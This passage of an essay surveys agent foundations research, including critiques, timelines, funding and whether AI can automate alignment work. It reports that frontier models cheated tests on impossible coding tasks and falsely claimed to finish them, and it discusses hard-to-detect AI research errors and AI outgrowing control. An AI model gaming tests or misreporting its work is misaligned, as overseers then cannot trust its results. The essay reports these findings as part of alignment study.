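Another critic that year, a newcomer to agent foundations who had spent much of college reading French philosophy, was uncomfortable with the field's resemblance to it. In the critic's account, Sigmund Freud had a useful idea about the unconscious, and later researchers kept what experiments supported. Jacques Lacan instead built on Freud's theory with his own symbols and equations while others were founding cognitive science. The critic said that Lacan's followers enjoyed decoding him and that the notation made his work look more exact than it was.

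The critic saw a milder version of this in Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". Critch began with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work from taking over their private life. He later defined a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between a system's inside and outside. The critic liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics gave a loose concept a precision it didn't have. The sharp left turn seemed to the critic a worse case, because whole scenarios depend on it and Soares had left it poorly specified.

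Several readers found the comparison unfair. One noted that the critic seemed to accuse the field of both too little rigour and too much formality, and that different philosophers would have illustrated each charge. Another listed about a dozen theorists and projects, including Kosoy and Wentworth, that didn't fit the description of people arguing by metaphor. The critic explained that the essay wasn't an attack on agent foundations as such, and said that theorists should state their assumptions openly so that others can judge whether a theory applies.

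A defender argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so theory is the only way to study one. The defender wrote that it was better to spend decades trying to invent a flashlight that shines through walls than to map the pavement under the street lamps. Someone else replied that the first superintelligence will probably resemble the systems that lead to it, so experiments on today's models can show which kind of agent the theory should be about. The defender answered that an AI might invent an entirely new kind of AI. If so, present systems would be a poor guide, but theorists would also have less reason to trust the experience of agents they started from.

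The most useful reply came from someone who loved the mathematics and had asked, in a university talk on the field in Tokyo, why so few people had applied these theories to language models if they apply to any agent. The papers the speaker had seen mostly just put decision theory puzzles to the models and recorded the answers, which requires no theory of agency. One could instead test whether Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian reasoner would, or whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions. Even a negative result would be informative, since it might show why the mathematics doesn't carry over to real systems.

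### Whether agency is like computation

Much of this dispute depends on Altair's comparison with computability, and part of the history he gives for it is doubtful. He wrote that Turing studied computation to build better computers. Two readers on LessWrong questioned this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he wasn't very confident in his version.

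The correction doesn't affect his main claim, because the theory still came before the machines. But it shows that Turing had an advantage over theorists of agency. Hilbert wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic. To show that no such method exists, Turing had to define exactly what a mechanical method is, and the definition proved useful because it let him settle the question. Theorists of agency have many puzzles, but none whose solution would show that they had defined an agent correctly.

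Alonzo Church defined computation through rules for rewriting formulas, while Turing used a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions look nothing alike, yet they cover exactly the same functions. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* gives the proof of this as an example of how much content the concept of computation has at its most abstract. When such different starting points lead to the same result, people have good reason to think they have found something real.

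Definitions of an agent have so far tended to fit things that lack other properties people expect of agents. Wentworth's market can't be exploited, yet it has no utility function. Kosoy's measure of agency needs a penalty for long descriptions to keep a rock from counting as an agent. Wentworth's test for a true name is that whatever fits the definition should also have those other properties, and neither definition has clearly passed it. The anonymous critic suspected that computation was an exception and that most intuitive ideas have no neat formal version, but one success isn't enough to show how many do.

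Even a perfect definition might leave out what developers need. The Kantian post distinguishes four levels at which people study computation: what any machine could compute, how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, what is practical in this universe, and what a particular physical device does. Results at one level can be useless at the next. For example, suppose one algorithm needs 10^30 × n² steps for a problem of size n, and another needs 2^n. Theorists call the first efficient and the second inefficient, but the second is faster for every n up to 113. For larger n, either algorithm would take at least hundreds of millions of years, even on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

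Many questions about AI safety belong to the lower levels. Nayebi's theorem is a good example of what Altair hopes for, because it applies to any system that bets well enough on the results of its actions, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. But someone still has to measure whether a given AI bets that well, and on which tasks. Even Kosoy, who doubts that anyone can extrapolate from data without a theory, accepts this division of labour.

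Altair's comparison with computability theory describes well what theorists could do once they had the right definition of an agent, which is to prove things about agents for decades without building one. He is still looking for that definition. The comparison is less encouraging about the search, because Turing had Hilbert's question to answer and Church's definition to check against his own.

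## Whether there is time for theory and whether AI could do it, 2024 to 2026

Altair expected to need a few more years to develop a theory worth testing. That would be an ordinary pace for mathematics, but it may be too slow if advanced AI arrives first. MIRI gave up on the work mainly for this reason. Theorists who carried on need either enough time or a way to work faster, and since 2024 AI has been the obvious candidate for speeding up their work.

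### Wentworth's timetable

In 2021 Wentworth guessed that AGI was 10 to 15 years away, but he wrote in *The Plan* that such forecasts hardly affected what he should work on. He would change strategy only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away, because that was how long he thought it would take to "slap something together" from whatever he understood by then. Until then, he expected even partial progress on the basic confusions to be worth far more than extra effort on anything else. He also expected to have a workable paradigm in about five years, roughly by the end of 2026.

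In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth said that his private estimate for the whole plan had been shorter, at about eight years. He had allowed roughly three years for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice, with some overlap. After the first year, he reported that theory was going considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower, and noted that this combination can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality. An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, had basically failed.

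On the private schedule, the core concepts were due around the end of 2024. That year, John Wentworth and David Lorell estimated that they would need to work three or four times as fast to feel on track. At their existing pace, work that had to be finished in ten years would take 30 to 40. Around the end of 2025, they described their search for the next piece after natural latents as "wide open, very exploratory".

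Some of their readers thought much more work remained than this. One compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended studying particular words in detail first. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had each added at least as much to the understanding of concepts, but later allowed that the number might be closer to 1,000. The same reader said that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Neither figure rests on a count, but the comparison with an economy is a serious objection to the timetable, because working four times as fast won't produce a compact theory of concepts if there isn't one.

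Wentworth's forecasts for AI changed too. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he guessed that AI was one transformer-sized breakthrough short of human level, and gave a 20 to 30 percent chance of AGI in about five years. By the end of 2024, his median guess was that people were overexcited about OpenAI's new reasoning models, in which case AGI was probably about ten years away and a slump in AI was likely within a year or so. The other main possibility he saw was that AI would be able to improve itself without human help in two to three years.

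The slump didn't come, and the founders of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit started in June 2026, say coding agents began improving rapidly in late 2025. This favours the shorter forecast, although it doesn't show that AI can improve itself unaided. If the shorter forecast is right, Wentworth should have changed strategy by mid-2026 at the latest under his 2021 rule.

In 2023 Kosoy was optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but not about how soon. She has kept working on it, and announced a paper, *Stringological sequence prediction I*, on LessWrong in April 2026. A short deadline threatens her plan more than Wentworth's, because she wants to finish the foundations before she studies the alignment design, whereas he hoped to get useful interpretability tools along the way.

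### Handing the work to AI

John Wentworth wrote at the end of 2024 that if AI was only two or three years from improving itself, any good outcome probably required handing much of alignment research to AI. A year later, he and Lorell still expected human understanding to be the main limit in that case, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop", output that looks plausible but is worthless. They therefore planned to keep working on foundations until very late.

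Suppose a theorist spends a third of the week on proofs, code and looking things up, and the rest on deciding what to define and whether the results mean anything. If AI did that third instantly, the research would go only 1.5 times as fast. To give Wentworth and Lorell the speed-up they wanted, AI would have to take over between two thirds and three quarters of the work, without giving them more to check.

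In March 2026 a forum user who had heard the mathematician Terence Tao talk about using AI to advance mathematics posted *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, asking whether AIs could search for insights and explain them to skilled people. Wentworth, who evidently wrote the main reply, said that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. He said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they could combine several such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

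By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Code had begun to speed up their programming dramatically, and it was good at running simple experiments, though its taste was mediocre. Someone later asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were more useful for theory. The reply was that they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge the rest. This is one two-person team's experience, and models have been changing quickly, but few people are better placed to judge whether an AI has contributed to their own theory.

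An AI that could do the novel part might also quickly become too capable to control. If it did in a month the century of theory that Soares thought was needed, it would be doing more than three years' worth a day, and it could presumably work on AI at a similar speed. A reader of the 2025 update raised this problem about a different scheme, in which developers would have an AI work out how to upload human minds. The developers would have to halt the AI's growth after it became capable enough to do the job but before it became too capable to control, and it might pass through that stage in a few days.

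Theorists at the UK's AI Security Institute give a more detailed account of why slop is hard to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the AIs aren't deliberately sabotaging anything. They call a research task, such as proving a theorem, crisp if it has a clear test of success, and fuzzy if it has none and experts may reasonably disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI to win human approval on such tasks favours mistakes that people don't notice, as Wentworth had argued about human feedback in general.

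Bowkis and colleagues also report that current models make errors that are easier to spot. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. AIs have also produced convincing but false proofs. A proof checker can catch those once someone has written the proof in a formal language, but no comparable tool exists for checking claims about what a result implies for safety.

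In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on later correction, because people might discover an error in a safety assessment only after they had released a misaligned AI. Agent foundations has some protection from this problem at first, since a bad definition of an agent does no harm before anyone relies on it, and critics can take years to find the flaw. That protection ends once developers use the definition to decide whether a system is safe, and it helps little if critics don't have years to work.

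In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith took some comfort in expecting companies to spend heavily on solving evaluation problems, because these also hold back the automation of other valuable work. But he thought the solution might come too late for alignment, and that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

The clearest progress so far has been on problems that people can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, with a comparison group of 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. According to its discussion of limitations, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The search for a definition of agency is research of that kind.

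### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

AI has meanwhile become much better at mathematics. Resolution gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which frontier AI recently disproved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number grows only very slightly faster than n.

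This is original mathematics, so it is hard to maintain that AI can only look things up. But every term in the problem had been exactly defined for 80 years, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Theorists of agency have few problems this well defined. Resolution's founders make the same distinction, writing that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". They say that AIs certainly don't yet match the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove, and they expect their own automation to look more like ordinary work with coding agents than like the successes on Erdős's problems.

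The theory of natural latents involves both proving theorems and choosing definitions. An AI that could settle overnight whether noisy natural latents imply noise-free ones would save Wentworth and Lorell weeks, but a proof would not show that mediation and redundancy were the right conditions to start from.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, though. Wentworth's test for a true name involves looking for things that fit a definition but not the concept, which is often a crisp task. An AI might run this test on hundreds of candidate definitions and reject any that counted a rock as an agent. People would still have to decide which properties a good definition must deliver, but they would find their mistakes much sooner.

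How much this helps depends on what is holding theorists back. Current AI could already speed them up considerably if they have plenty of plausible definitions and can't tell which ones work, but ruling out definitions faster won't produce a good one if they have none. The March 2026 reply suggests that AI wasn't yet supplying new ideas, at least to Wentworth and Lorell.

### Who pays for theory now

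Theory has recently attracted far more money than when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, though most of it isn't for agent foundations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that included learning theory among its research areas. AISI's reason, which Kosoy and Soares would recognize, is that training data fix a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Without a theory of training, it warns, people are "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error".

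But most questions on AISI's list concern neural networks, such as whether a few measurable quantities could predict how a training run will turn out. One question, which does come from Kosoy's agenda, is how to find a language of hypotheses in which both the best plan and the regret can be computed in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. This is close to the frugal language she has been looking for, and AISI wants it so that proofs about alignment can apply to agents that run on real hardware.

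In June 2026 several of AISI's alignment researchers left to found a larger organization with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They included Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who had helped write the warning about automated alignment published less than four weeks earlier. The organization launched as Sequent, was later renamed Resolution, and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is ten times the reserve MIRI expected to hold at the end of 2024. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, where Daniel Dewey had doubted MIRI's approach.

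Resolution accepts the founders' 2014 argument that experiments alone are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligence before anyone builds it, but doesn't accept that researchers first need a general account of agents. It lists agent foundations under game theory, as one of many areas it might share with other groups, and expects to apply some of the ideas to language models. It wants guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, rather than a proof that neural networks are safe, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

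Resolution's founders also give a newer reason for doing theory, that it helps people sort through research done by AI. Suppose AIs generate 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experimental test passes all the good ones and a tenth of the bad. About 9 percent of the 109 ideas that pass are good. If a theoretical check is equally strict and its errors are unrelated to the experiment's, about 20 ideas pass both, and half of them are good. If the same bad ideas pass both tests, the second test adds nothing. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have many such shared errors, so the benefit depends on whether theory catches bad ideas that experiments miss.

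Jack Clark welcomed the organization in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He thinks companies can monitor and repair the failures of today's systems, but that people need better alignment methods before AIs start building large parts of their successors. Someone can support theory for this reason without having a view on whether agency has a compact mathematical description.

Theorists who do hold that view have relied on smaller and less certain support, as Demski's search for funding showed. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, but it doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer openings for beginners, at a time when they expect new ideas to become more valuable because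 AI can do more of the routine work.
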